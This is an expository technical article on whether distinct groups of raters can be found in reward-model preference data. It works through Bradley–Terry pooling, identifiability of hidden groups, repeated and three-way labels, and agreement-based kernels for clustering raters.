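# Finding distinct groups of raters in reward-model training data by clustering from comparisons alone

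## Preference labels, similarity comparisons and the problem of pooled raters

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's choices. A rater reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. The usual method pools the choices as though one person had made them all. If the raters fall into groups with opposed tastes or values, the pooled scores don't show it. Comparison-based clustering is one possible way to look for such groups. Machine learning researchers developed it to group objects when they know only which pairs are more alike than others. They have mostly tried it on things like food, cars and images, and less often on raters.

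### How choices become a reward model

A large language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate written demonstrations of good answers. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer to demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers then move on to comparisons, because comparing two answers is much easier than composing an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second. The prompt with its two responses is a response pair, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Few people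 would dispute this label, since the losing answer was out of date, but many pairs are less clear-cut.

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

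The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95, so a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. To produce the scores, developers replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, so the finished reward model can also score responses that no rater saw.

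The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The labels therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality. In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The chatbot can then pick up any errors in how the scores represent people's preferences.

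Developers still use human preferences to build leading AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in later stages of training.

### What pooling does to opposed preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula has one score for each response and no term for the rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that real datasets mix anonymous raters who differ in taste, values and expertise, while the standard methods assume that all raters share the same preferences.

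A small calculation shows what happens to the differences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a pool in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Let A be a direct response and B a cautious one, and suppose that every rater labels this pair once and always follows their own taste. Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B). The average log-probability of the labels is then

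0.6 log σ(d) + 0.4 log σ(−d)

and this is largest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A population with no groups can give the same result. If every rater chooses A six times out of ten, the share of labels for A is again 60%, and the fitted difference is again 0.41. This number therefore can't distinguish two camps with firm and opposite views from a weak preference shared by every rater. The reward model will favour direct answers in both cases, which suits everyone a little in the second population but goes against what two raters in five consistently want in the first.

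A pooled reward model's scores do differ between unanimous agreement and an even split, although Gârbacea says the model cannot distinguish them. Unanimous labels push the fitted difference in scores as high as the training procedure allows, whereas an even split brings it to zero. But general indifference also produces a difference of zero, so a developer who sees that result cannot tell whether the raters did not care or had strong, opposing preferences.

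With three responses, the ranking itself can be wrong. Suppose that 60% of raters rank A above B and B above C, that the other 40% rank B above C and C above A, and that everyone labels all three pairs. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B wins all of its comparisons with C. Summing each response's win rates gives 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by these totals, so it puts B on top even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

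*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved the general result behind this example. When the labels depend on something the data do not record, such as the type of rater, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to choose an option that would beat every other head to head, as A does here. Developers who pool raters are therefore using a voting rule, though they rarely choose it as one.

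Echenique and colleagues propose to address this problem by recording how long each rater takes to decide, since quick choices tend to go with strong preferences. Their method recovers an average preference and leaves the raters anonymous. Looking for groups requires more detailed data, because someone must have recorded which rater gave which label. If the groups are real, it is also more informative, because a developer could see who disagrees with whom before deciding what to do about it.

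### Clustering, and two kinds of comparison

Clustering means sorting objects into groups of similar ones. A cook who sorts a pile of recipes without preset headings is clustering them.

Linkage is a family of bottom-up clustering methods. With five dishes, such as lemon tart, cheesecake, beef stew, lamb curry and green salad, each dish starts as its own cluster. The method merges the two most similar clusters, perhaps the tart and the cheesecake, and then repeats this step with the clusters that remain, perhaps merging the stew and the curry next, until only one cluster is left. The order of the merges forms a tree. Cutting the tree just before the last merge leaves two groups, which here might be the desserts and the savoury dishes. Linkage methods differ in how they compare clusters that contain several objects.

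Clustering requires knowing which things are more similar, and nobody has a formula for how similar two dishes are. Researchers therefore ask people to make comparisons. *Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (Perrot, Esser and Ghoshdastidar, 2020) defines two forms. A triplet comparison states that object i is more similar to j than to k, for example that cheesecake tastes more like lemon tart than like beef stew. Object i, here the cheesecake, is the anchor. A quadruplet comparison states that i and j are more similar to each other than k and l are, for example that the tart and the cheesecake are more alike than the stew and the salad. Psychologists have long used the triplet form in the laboratory. In an experiment that Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg reanalyse in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019), participants saw a picture of a tilted surface covered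 in dots and said which of two other pictures looked more like it.

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of objects. A hundred objects allow 485,100 triplet questions and more than twelve million comparisons between one pair of objects and another, and no study collects them all. Comparisons are called active if the algorithm can choose which ones to request, and passive if it must work with a fixed set. A finished preference dataset is passive because the algorithm can't request more comparisons.

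### A preference is not a similarity

Preference labels and triplet comparisons are easy to confuse because both record which of two things somebody picked. A preference label, such as "Ana chose response A over response B", compares the quality of responses. The clustering methods were built for statements such as "Ana is more like Ben than like Carla", which compare the similarity of the objects being clustered. In the studies of food, people supply the judgments and the dishes are the objects. When the aim is to find groups of raters, the raters are the objects, and a preference dataset contains no judgments of how alike they are.

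It therefore makes no sense to feed the labels directly into a comparison-based algorithm. If we know only that Ana prefers A to B, we can't tell whether A and B are similar, let alone whether Ana and Ben are. We first have to convert choices between responses into statements about the similarity of raters, for instance by counting how often two raters made the same choice. A theorem about clustering from comparisons applies to raters only if the converted comparisons satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

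### Why work from comparisons, and why without coordinates

Researchers usually collect comparisons because people are better at them than at giving numerical ratings. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons*, call it widely accepted that people judge relative similarity more reliably than they give it a number, such as "the similarity between A and B is 0.8". *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* offers some direct evidence for the broader claim that relative judgments are steadier. Its participants judged faces on a trait, then repeated the task in a second session. Answers from the two sessions correlated at 0.66 on average for people who picked the highest and lowest faces, and at 0.53 for people who rated each face on a numbered scale. Comparisons also combine well across people. *Material fictions*, which used triplets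 to study how materials look in computer-generated images, notes that pooling triplet answers avoids the problem of participants having different internal scales.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that numerical scores were often much noisier per answer than comparisons across a variety of tasks. But a comparison yields only a single bit, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, so comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough.

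This argument applies only partly to raters, because a computer derives the comparisons between them and human skill at judging similarity isn't involved. But there is still some reason to distrust raw numbers. We can conclude little from Ana and Ben agreeing on 70% of their labels unless we know how hard the response pairs were. It is safer to rely on the fact that Ana agreed with Ben more often than with Carla on the same pairs.

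Most researchers turn comparisons into an embedding, which *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) calls the most widely used principle in the field. An embedding gives every object coordinates, so that the distances between points reflect how similar the objects are. For example, someone with a long list of statements such as "Leeds is nearer to York than to Bristol" could place the towns on paper in roughly the right arrangement without a map. Any standard clustering method can then run on the coordinates.

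The analyst has to fix the number of dimensions in an embedding beforehand. Two are right for a map of towns, but nobody knows the right number for people's preferences. On a flat sheet, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. Five groups of raters that all differ equally from one another need four dimensions, and a two-dimensional embedding will wrongly show some of them as neighbours. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) notes that the result also often depends on a random starting arrangement, and that the algorithms are very slow on large datasets. *Foundations of Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (Ghoshdastidar, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2018) observed that the known worst-case error bounds for embeddings were too weak to support any reasonable guarantee for a clustering built on them.

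However, embeddings can require fewer comparisons. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that placing 15 objects in two dimensions takes about 120 triplets, while sorting all 105 pairwise distances without assuming a geometry takes about 700. The assumption is worth making if the objects really vary in only one or two ways, as tilted surfaces do. But the number of ways in which raters vary is part of what we want to find out, and this is the best reason for trying to avoid coordinates.

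### Planted groups and exact recovery

Linkage produces a tree whether or not the objects form groups, so a tidy tree is not by itself evidence of groups. To test a method, researchers need data whose true groups they know. They can generate such data from a planted partition, a random model with groups built in. In the version that Perrot and colleagues use, every object belongs to a group, and each pair of objects gets a random similarity, drawn from one distribution if the two share a group and from another if they do not. Similarities tend to be higher within groups. The method receives only a sample of comparisons, not the similarities themselves, and is used to recover the groups from that sample. Some of the comparisons are flipped at random to imitate mistaken answers.

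Exact recovery means that the method assigns every object to its true group, with high probability. A method that places 199 out of 200 raters correctly has therefore failed. In the main theorem of Perrot and colleagues, the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/n for n objects, or 99.5% for 200 raters. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues plant groups inside larger groups and require the method to recover the whole tree. Such results guarantee recovery if the data come from the planted model and there are enough comparisons. Preference labels come from people, who get tired, contradict themselves and may never have seen the same response pairs. Can comparisons derived from these labels reveal real groups of raters, and do the guarantees still hold when the labels don't come from a specified model?

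## When preference data can reveal hidden groups at all

A clustering method can only find groups that leave some trace in the data. Statisticians study this under the name of identifiability. By the definition in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a model is identifiable if two different sets of scores never produce the same distribution of comparisons. The definition sets aside sampling error and computing time. It imagines an analyst who has unlimited labels of a given kind and so knows every choice probability exactly. If a population with groups and a population without them give this analyst the same probabilities, no method can tell the two apart, and more labels of the same kind won't help. (Swapping the names of two groups also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but statisticians ignore that ambiguity because it is harmless.)

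Whether groups of raters can be identified depends heavily on what the developer recorded. Datasets range from one anonymous label per rater to many labels per rater, linked by a rater identifier.

### One anonymous label from each rater

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that anonymous labels can hide a complete split among raters. They describe each response to a prompt by a list of numbers, ψ, which might measure its relevance, informativeness and style. Each rater has a matching list of weights, β, and the rater's reward for a response is the weighted sum β·ψ. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these personal rewards, so a rater picks A over B with probability σ(z), where z = β·(ψ(A) − ψ(B)).

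Suppose that half the raters have weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −β. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the share of labels for A is

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

On a pair with z = 2, 88% of the β raters choose A and 12% of the −β raters do. On a pair with z = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Averaged over the two groups, every pair comes out at 50%, as it would if no rater had any preferences. Even with infinitely many raters and every possible response pair, an analyst could not tell this mixed population from one with no preferences. The same cancellation happens for any reward function r and its opposite −r, not only for weighted sums.

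The two camps need not be equal in size. If 60% of raters have weights β and 40% have −β, the share for A is 0.4 + 0.2σ(z). The share is the same on every pair if 20% have weights β and the other 80% are indifferent, even though nobody in that population opposes the β raters.

An older result from economics explains the cancellation. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, studied shoppers whose tastes vary, using the same formula. Near zero, the logistic function expands as

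σ(z) = ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …

with only odd powers of z after the constant. Averaging over raters therefore reveals the average of z, of z³ and so on, but never the average of z², which would show how widely tastes are spread. Mirror-image camps cancel in every odd power.

### What an even split can mean

The logistic formula is not the only source of the trouble. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, dropped both the formula and the features and looked at one response pair at a time. In their model each rater has a stable type. A rater may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, perhaps because the responses seem equally good. The interface demands a choice anyway, so a rater without a preference tosses a fair coin. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average for one type is its lean, which runs from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A).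 Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ is the average lean.
- τ is the variance of the lean across types, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement.
- α is the average chance that a rater has no strict preference.

Anonymous labels fix only μ, because the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. The other two numbers can take any values in the region

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

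Both upper limits hold because a type that lacks a preference 30% of the time, for example, can lean by at most 0.7 in either direction. Averaging this rule over the types gives the limit on α. The size of a lean is never more than 1, so its square is never larger than its size. The average squared lean, which equals τ + μ², is therefore at most 1 − α, and this gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues also constructed a population for every point of the region, so the region cannot be made smaller.

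When the labels split evenly, μ is 0 and the region is a triangle whose corners represent three very different cases. In the first, every rater has a strict preference each time, but it flips at random (τ = 0, α = 0). In the second, half the raters always choose A and half always choose B (τ = 1, α = 0). In the third, no rater has a preference and they all choose by tossing a coin (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, serve the two groups separately in the second and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only anonymous labels to decide between two of these cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

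*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that the labels encode the overall probability of each choice, whatever process produced them. That probability is enough to predict the next anonymous label, but not to determine whether any groups exist.

Even the average lean can be recovered from the labels only if raters with no preference break ties as a fair coin would. Suppose that 40% of raters have no preference and always click the response on the left, while the others split evenly. The left response then gets 70% of the labels, although raters don't prefer it on balance. In general, the labels determine only μ + cα, where μ is the average lean, α is the share of raters with no preference, and c is the bias in how they break ties. If c is unknown, μ can't be recovered. Developers can remove the effect of a left-clicking habit from the totals by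 randomly swapping the positions, but this doesn't correct for a habit of picking the longer response.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

Some assumptions do make groups detectable in anonymous data. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered exactly two groups comparing the same items, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. With five or more items, the pairwise probabilities determine both groups' scores and sizes, except in a measure-zero set of cases, which randomly drawn scores would practically never hit. Counting knowns and unknowns suggests why the theorem starts at five. Five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns (four free scores in each group and the groups' relative size), while four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

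This theorem is an important qualification to the negative results, but it is of limited help with preference data. Mirror-image camps are among the exceptional cases, and populations close to them will be hard to distinguish in any finite sample. Many prompts have only two responses, and each such prompt adds one known probability but two unknown score differences. The theorem also assumes the number of groups is known, which is part of what an analyst looking for groups wants to find out.

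Economists have used other restrictions. Bajari and colleagues note that two-way choices suffice if a rater's weights on different features are statistically independent, because the analyst can then work out the missing even moments from the odd ones. But groups of raters differ in combinations of tastes, such as liking both brevity and bluntness, so assuming independence rules out much of what the analyst is looking for. Earlier work assumed instead that everyone likes some feature, such as accuracy, and that all the features vary over an unlimited range. It is plausible for many prompts that everyone likes accuracy, and this rules out a group with weights −β, exactly opposite to another group's β. The unlimited range is much less realistic for text.

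### Two labels from the same rater

A small amount of information about raters changes what can be learned from their comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that without it, no method can learn from anonymous labels which of two responses has the higher average reward, even if there are only two types of rater. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A by 1.53 points of reward and 40% prefer B by 4. The labels split evenly, and the average reward favours B by about 0.7. If the preferences for A and B are swapped, the labels still split evenly but the average favours A. The paper also proves that no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as most practical methods do, can reliably estimate how much the types differ.

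Their remedy is to collect two labels from the same rater and record that they came from the same person. They train a second model to predict how often one rater makes a given choice on each of two response pairs, then apply it to the same pair twice. If a type chooses A with probability p, a rater of that type chooses A both times with probability p². The average of p² across types, minus the square of the average p, is the variance of p. Dividing by the squared slope of σ gives an approximate variance of the reward difference. The two training labels can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model must then generalise well to repeated pairs.

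Saravanan and colleagues get at the same variation more directly, by having raters label a pair a second time. They derive a simple identity for any response pair:

(chance that two different raters disagree) − (chance that one rater disagrees with their own earlier label) = τ/2

With choices coded as +1 and −1, two labels differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different raters and μ² + τ, the average squared lean, for one rater labelling twice. Two different raters therefore disagree more often than one rater labelling twice, and the difference in probability is τ/2.

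If a population has two equal groups, one choosing A 90% of the time and the other 10%, two raters picked at random disagree half the time. A single rater labelling the same comparison twice gives different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The gap between these rates is 32 percentage points, so τ is 0.64. The table lists this population alongside the three extreme worlds.

| Population | Share choosing A | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees on a repeat | τ | Share abstaining if allowed |
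|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's preference flips at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two camps that never waver | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Two camps, each 90% consistent | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0.64 | 0% |

Repeating comparisons reveals the stable division among raters but can't separate noise from ties. Letting raters abstain separates noise from ties but doesn't reveal the division, so a developer who wants to measure all three needs both methods.

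The identity assumes that a rater's type stays fixed and that the second answer is otherwise independent of the first. But raters may remember their first answer and repeat it. If every rater repeats their first answer 30% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, same-rater disagreement falls from 50% to 35%, and the identity gives a τ of 0.3 when the true value is 0. Tastes that drift between sessions have the opposite effect and hide real divisions.

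The method can also require many labels per pair. Saravanan and colleagues' bounds require about 3,800 repeated labels and 15,300 single ones to estimate τ and α closely enough to classify one pair with 95% confidence, when both values lie at least 0.2 from the thresholds. These are worst-case figures, and in their simulations a rule with 512 single labels for each pair did well with far fewer repeats and abstentions. Still, few developers will collect hundreds of labels on one pair, so in practice most would have to pool evidence across pairs.

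A positive τ also doesn't show that there are groups. If leans are spread evenly from −1 to +1, τ is one third. Two camps with leans of about −0.58 and +0.58 have the same τ, and two labels from each rater can't distinguish them from the even spread. Three can't either, because both populations are symmetrical around zero. With four labels on the same pair, the populations differ slightly. All four labels agree 40% of the time under the even spread and 38.9% of the time with two camps. τ also counts any lasting difference between raters, so a misunderstanding of the instructions shared by some raters would look the same as a difference in values.

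### A choice among three responses

Another remedy is to keep raters anonymous but have them pick the best of three responses. The preferences of the mirror-image camps then no longer cancel out. Suppose one response is worth 2 to the β raters and −2 to the −β raters, and the other two are worth 0 to everyone. The first response wins 79% of the time among the β raters and 6% among the −β raters, or 42.5% overall, whereas indifferent raters would choose it a third of the time. The divisive response wins more than a third of the time because most of its supporters pick it, while its opponents split their choices between the other two.

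This appears as a squared term in the expansion around zero. If one response is worth a and J alternatives are worth 0, the chance of choosing it is e^a/(J + e^a), and the second derivative at a = 0 is J(J − 1)/(J + 1)³. With one alternative, this derivative is zero, which is why two-way choices give no information about the spread of tastes. With two alternatives, it is 2/27, so the average of a² affects the observed choices.

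Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, published the general theorem, and Chidambaram and colleagues carried it over to preference data. When rewards are weighted sums and choices follow the logistic formula, one three-way choice from each of infinitely many raters determines the whole distribution of β, on these conditions:

- The distribution of β does not have extremely heavy tails. The technical requirement, Carleman's condition, limits how fast its moments grow, and normal and uniform distributions meet it.
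- The features of the responses vary continuously in some region around zero, which can be small.
- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the prompts and responses that the rater sees.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a parallel result with a different model, in which rewards vary across the population according to a joint normal distribution. The correlations between rewards for different items can be determined from three-way choices but not from two-way choices. The practical gains were small. On a sushi dataset in which everyone had ranked every item, the task was to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard model without correlations. On jokes and films, the two models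 were about equally accurate. The researchers attribute the small gains to strong average effects, meaning that some items are more popular than others.

The theorem's conditions are also harder to meet with chatbot responses than with shopping data. Reward models end in a layer that takes a weighted sum of features, so linear rewards are a reasonable approximation if the features are good. But a developer who learns the features from pooled labels may lose the ones raters disagree on, because opposing preferences cancel out. Chidambaram and colleagues leave non-linear rewards as an open question.

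The stated justification for the independence condition is that developers assign prompts at random. This is reasonable for a paid labelling project that does this, but wrong for a chatbot whose users judge answers to their own questions. For example, programmers and nurses might have identical tastes, all preferring short code and cautious medical advice. If each profession asks only about its own work, the labels will look as if they came from one group that likes brevity and another that likes caution.

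Bajari and colleagues warn that their proof does not rule out an ill-posed estimation problem, in which small errors in the choice probabilities produce large errors in the estimated distribution of tastes.

A more basic limitation is that three-way choices reveal, at best, the make-up of the population. A developer could learn that 30% of raters favour caution without knowing which ones do, but clustering has to assign each rater to a group. Chidambaram and colleagues can work with this limitation because their algorithm, EM-DPO, fits a model to each group and never has to place a rater with certainty.

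### Many labels from each known rater

Ordinary two-way choices are enough to recover an identified rater's β if that rater labels enough pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that an analyst who knows the rater's choice probabilities on a varied set of pairs can solve for β. Each probability p converts to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal β·(ψ(A) − ψ(B)), and the analyst needs as many independent equations as there are features. But a label records a single choice, not a probability, and a realistic reward model has many features, so few people would label enough pairs.

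Clustering requires less because it only has to establish which raters resemble one another, but it still needs more than one label from each rater. The earlier methods for separating mixed groups that Zhang and colleagues review generally rely on several comparisons known to come from the same person or type of person, and one method needs at least three.

In a favourable case, 200 raters form two equal groups and label only contested pairs, on which the groups' typical preferences are opposite. Each rater follows their group's preference 80% of the time. The analyst already knows what each group prefers and only has to place each rater with the group that matches most of their labels. On average, the analyst misplaces about 40 raters with one label each, about 12 with five, and fewer than one with fifteen. With 25 labels each, the chance of placing all 200 correctly is about 93%. If only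 one pair in five is contested, each rater must label about 125 pairs to supply those 25 labels. An analyst who doesn't know the groups' preferences in advance will usually need more.

Clustering raters therefore requires at least an identifier for each rater and several labels from each. Without identifiers, an analyst can't tell which labels came from the same rater. With only one label per rater, the analyst can at most separate those who chose A from those who chose B. A method that compares raters directly also needs them to have labelled some of the same response pairs.

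## Measuring similarity between raters from their labels

An analyst can use raters' choices between responses to measure how similar the raters are in two ways. One is to treat each choice as showing which response is closer to the rater. The other is to count how often each two raters agree and rank the counts. If all the raters have labelled the same pairs of responses, both methods give the same order of similarity.

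### Six raters and twenty response pairs

To illustrate both translations, suppose six raters, A to F, each label the same 20 response pairs. A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F the other. The groups' typical preferences are opposite on 11 of the pairs, which are therefore contested, and the same on the other nine.

Every rater sometimes slips, meaning that they choose against their usual preference. A, B, D and E each slip on two uncontested pairs, and no two of them slip on the same pair. C slips on four contested pairs and F on two other contested pairs. The table shows how many of the 20 pairs any two raters agreed on.

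| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| **B** | | 14 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| **C** | | | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| **D** | | | | 16 | 16 |
| **E** | | | | | 16 |

A and B agree on 16 of the 20 pairs and disagree only on the four where one of them slipped. A and D agree on five, because they disagree on all 11 contested pairs and on four others where one of them slipped.

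The entry for C and F is surprising because they belong to different groups but agree on 15 pairs. They agree on all nine uncontested pairs, and C's four slips and F's two lead them to agree on six contested ones. C agrees with A, a member of its own group, on only 14 pairs, even though C sides with that group on seven of the 11 contested pairs. The misleading count for C and F can affect how a linkage method merges the six raters.

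### Reading a choice as closeness

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed what is now called the unfolding model, which places people and the things they choose between in one space. Each person has an ideal point, the position of an imaginary perfect option, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In the notation of *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*, individual y prefers x_i to x_j exactly when |y − x_i| < |y − x_j|. Under this model, rater u prefers response a to response b when u is closer to a than to b, so each preference label is a triplet comparison with the rater as the anchor.

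For example, a rater whose ideal answer is 150 words long prefers a 200-word answer to a 600-word one, and so does a rater whose ideal is 350 words. The label shows only that the rater's ideal is below 400 words, the midpoint between the two answers. In a space with more dimensions, each label likewise places the rater on one side of a dividing plane. In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) worked out how many such labels it takes to locate a rater. If the positions of the items are known and suitably random, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the error allowed. The position never becomes exact because, as Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, any finite set of preferences leaves a region of possible positions.

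Researchers already use ideal points in reward models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, write the chance that a rater with ideal point u prefers a to b as

P(a preferred to b) = h(dist²(b, u) − dist²(a, u))

where h is an increasing function that turns the difference into a probability. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the score of a response set to minus its squared distance from the rater's ideal. The triplet is then only probably correct, and errors are most common when the two responses are about equally far away. Chen and colleagues also warn that it is often too strong to assume we know which distance matches people's sense of similarity, so their method learns one from the data.

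### Where the ideal-point reading fails

An ideal point implies that a response can have too much of a quality as well as too little. This is plausible for length or formality, but much less so for accuracy, since few people would reject an answer for being more correct than they wanted. *Spherical Preferences* (2019) formalizes this contrast. Under its axioms, a person for whom more is always better has linear preferences, so a weighted sum of the qualities represents those preferences and no ideal point exists.

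Psychologists face the same choice when they design tests, and *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) reviews the evidence. In ability tests, a more able person is more likely to get any question right, so "more is better" models fit. With attitudes, people tend to endorse the statements nearest their own position, so a political moderate agrees most strongly with moderate statements. When attitudes vary along a single line, principal components analysis, a standard method that assumes "more is better", finds two dimensions, and the second is an artefact. An analyst studying raters could mistake that second dimension for a real difference in taste.

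The ideal-point model can represent a "more is better" rater by placing the ideal point extremely far away. But on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, raters with ideal points of 1,000 and 1,000,000 make identical choices, even though their ideal points are almost a million units apart. Distances between fitted ideal points are therefore an unreliable measure of how much two raters differ.

The space also needs enough dimensions to fit the raters' rankings. Suppose three responses are formal, friendly and funny. One rater ranks them in that order, a second prefers friendly, then funny, then formal, and a third prefers funny, then formal, then friendly. A line can't represent all three raters, because each response comes last for one of them, and the response in the middle of a line is never the farthest from anyone. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022)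 builds on a proof that such conflicts exist whenever the space has fewer dimensions than both the number of raters minus one and the number of responses minus one. With 500 raters and at least as many responses, fitting every possible set of rankings takes at least 499 dimensions. The paper also proves that when the dimensions are few, almost all sets of rankings can fail to fit. The calculation overstates the problem for preference data, because it draws rankings completely at random and real raters have far more in common than that.

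These difficulties come from the coordinates. Without them, the triplet reading assumes only that each rater ranks the responses consistently, because any such rankings fit some set of distances. For example, each rater's distances to the responses can increase from 1 for the favourite to 2 for the least liked, with all other distances, between raters and between responses, set to 1.5. Every preference then matches a distance. The distances also obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because any two of them add up to at least 2 and none exceeds 2. The three raters above and people who always want more accuracy therefore fit, but a rater with circular preferences doesn't.

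This freedom also means the triplets alone don't constrain how far apart two raters are. In the construction above, all raters are 1.5 apart whatever they chose. So the analyst has to decide how shared choices should count as similarity.

### The kernel k₁ counts agreements

Kleindessner and von Luxburg proposed a measure of this kind, a kernel that needs only triplets. A kernel is a function that gives a similarity score for any two objects. To compare two objects, their kernel k₁ in effect ranks all the other objects by distance from each of the two, then uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings match. Kendall's tau, a standard correlation between rankings, is the share of pairs of items that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

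A dataset seldom contains enough triplets for full rankings, so k₁ uses the triplets that exist. With raters as anchors, it works as follows:

1. Make a list for rater u with one entry for every response pair in the dataset. The entry is +1 if u chose the first response, −1 if u chose the second and 0 if u did not label the pair.
2. Divide the list by √m_u, where m_u is the number of pairs that u labelled, so that prolific raters don't get larger scores.
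3. Multiply the lists of two raters entry by entry and add up the products.

A product is positive where the raters made the same choice, negative where they made opposite choices and zero where either gave no label. Therefore

k₁(u, v) = (agreements − disagreements) / √(m_u m_v)

If two raters labelled the same m pairs, k₁ is twice their agreement rate minus one. In the six-rater example, A and B get (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6, C and F get 0.5, A and C get 0.4, and A and D get −0.5. If two raters had each ranked every response to a single prompt, k₁ would equal Kendall's tau. The formula does not depend on the ideal-point model, so an analyst who rejects that model can still use k₁ as a measure of agreement.

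When a rater has labelled the same pair several times, Kleindessner and von Luxburg replace the entry with the number of times the rater chose a minus the number of times they chose b, divided by the total. Two choices of a and one of b give 1/3, and one of each gives 0. They then rescale the list of entries to unit length. A rater who contradicts themselves on a pair therefore has less influence on that pair, which seems right for labels that could be slips.

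The formula works less well when raters share few pairs. Suppose four raters have labelled 60 pairs each. Two of them share three pairs and agree on all three, so k₁ is 3/60, or 0.05. The other two share 30 pairs and agree on 18, so k₁ is (18 − 12)/60, or 0.10. The second score is higher even though those raters agree on only 60% of their shared pairs. Low scores for small overlaps are reasonable up to a point, since three agreements are weak evidence, but they also make k₁ depend on who received which pairs. If a labelling company gives two teams different batches of pairs, raters within a team will mostly have positive scores, because people agree on easy pairs, and raters in different teams will score exactly zero. Clustering on k₁ would then group the raters by team.

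### Why the kernel k₂ is unavailable

Kleindessner and von Luxburg define a second kernel, k₂, which reverses the roles. To compare objects x and y, it takes a third object i as the anchor and a fourth object j, and checks whether "i is closer to x than to j" and "i is closer to y than to j" are both true or both false. It treats x and y as similar if the two statements tend to agree across all available i and j.

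To measure the similarity between two raters, k₂ needs triplets that compare raters, such as "response a is closer to Ana than to Ben". Preference labels never have this form, because the rater is always the anchor and the things compared are always responses. Every entry in a rater's list for k₂ is therefore zero, and so is every k₂ score between raters, no matter how many preference labels there are.

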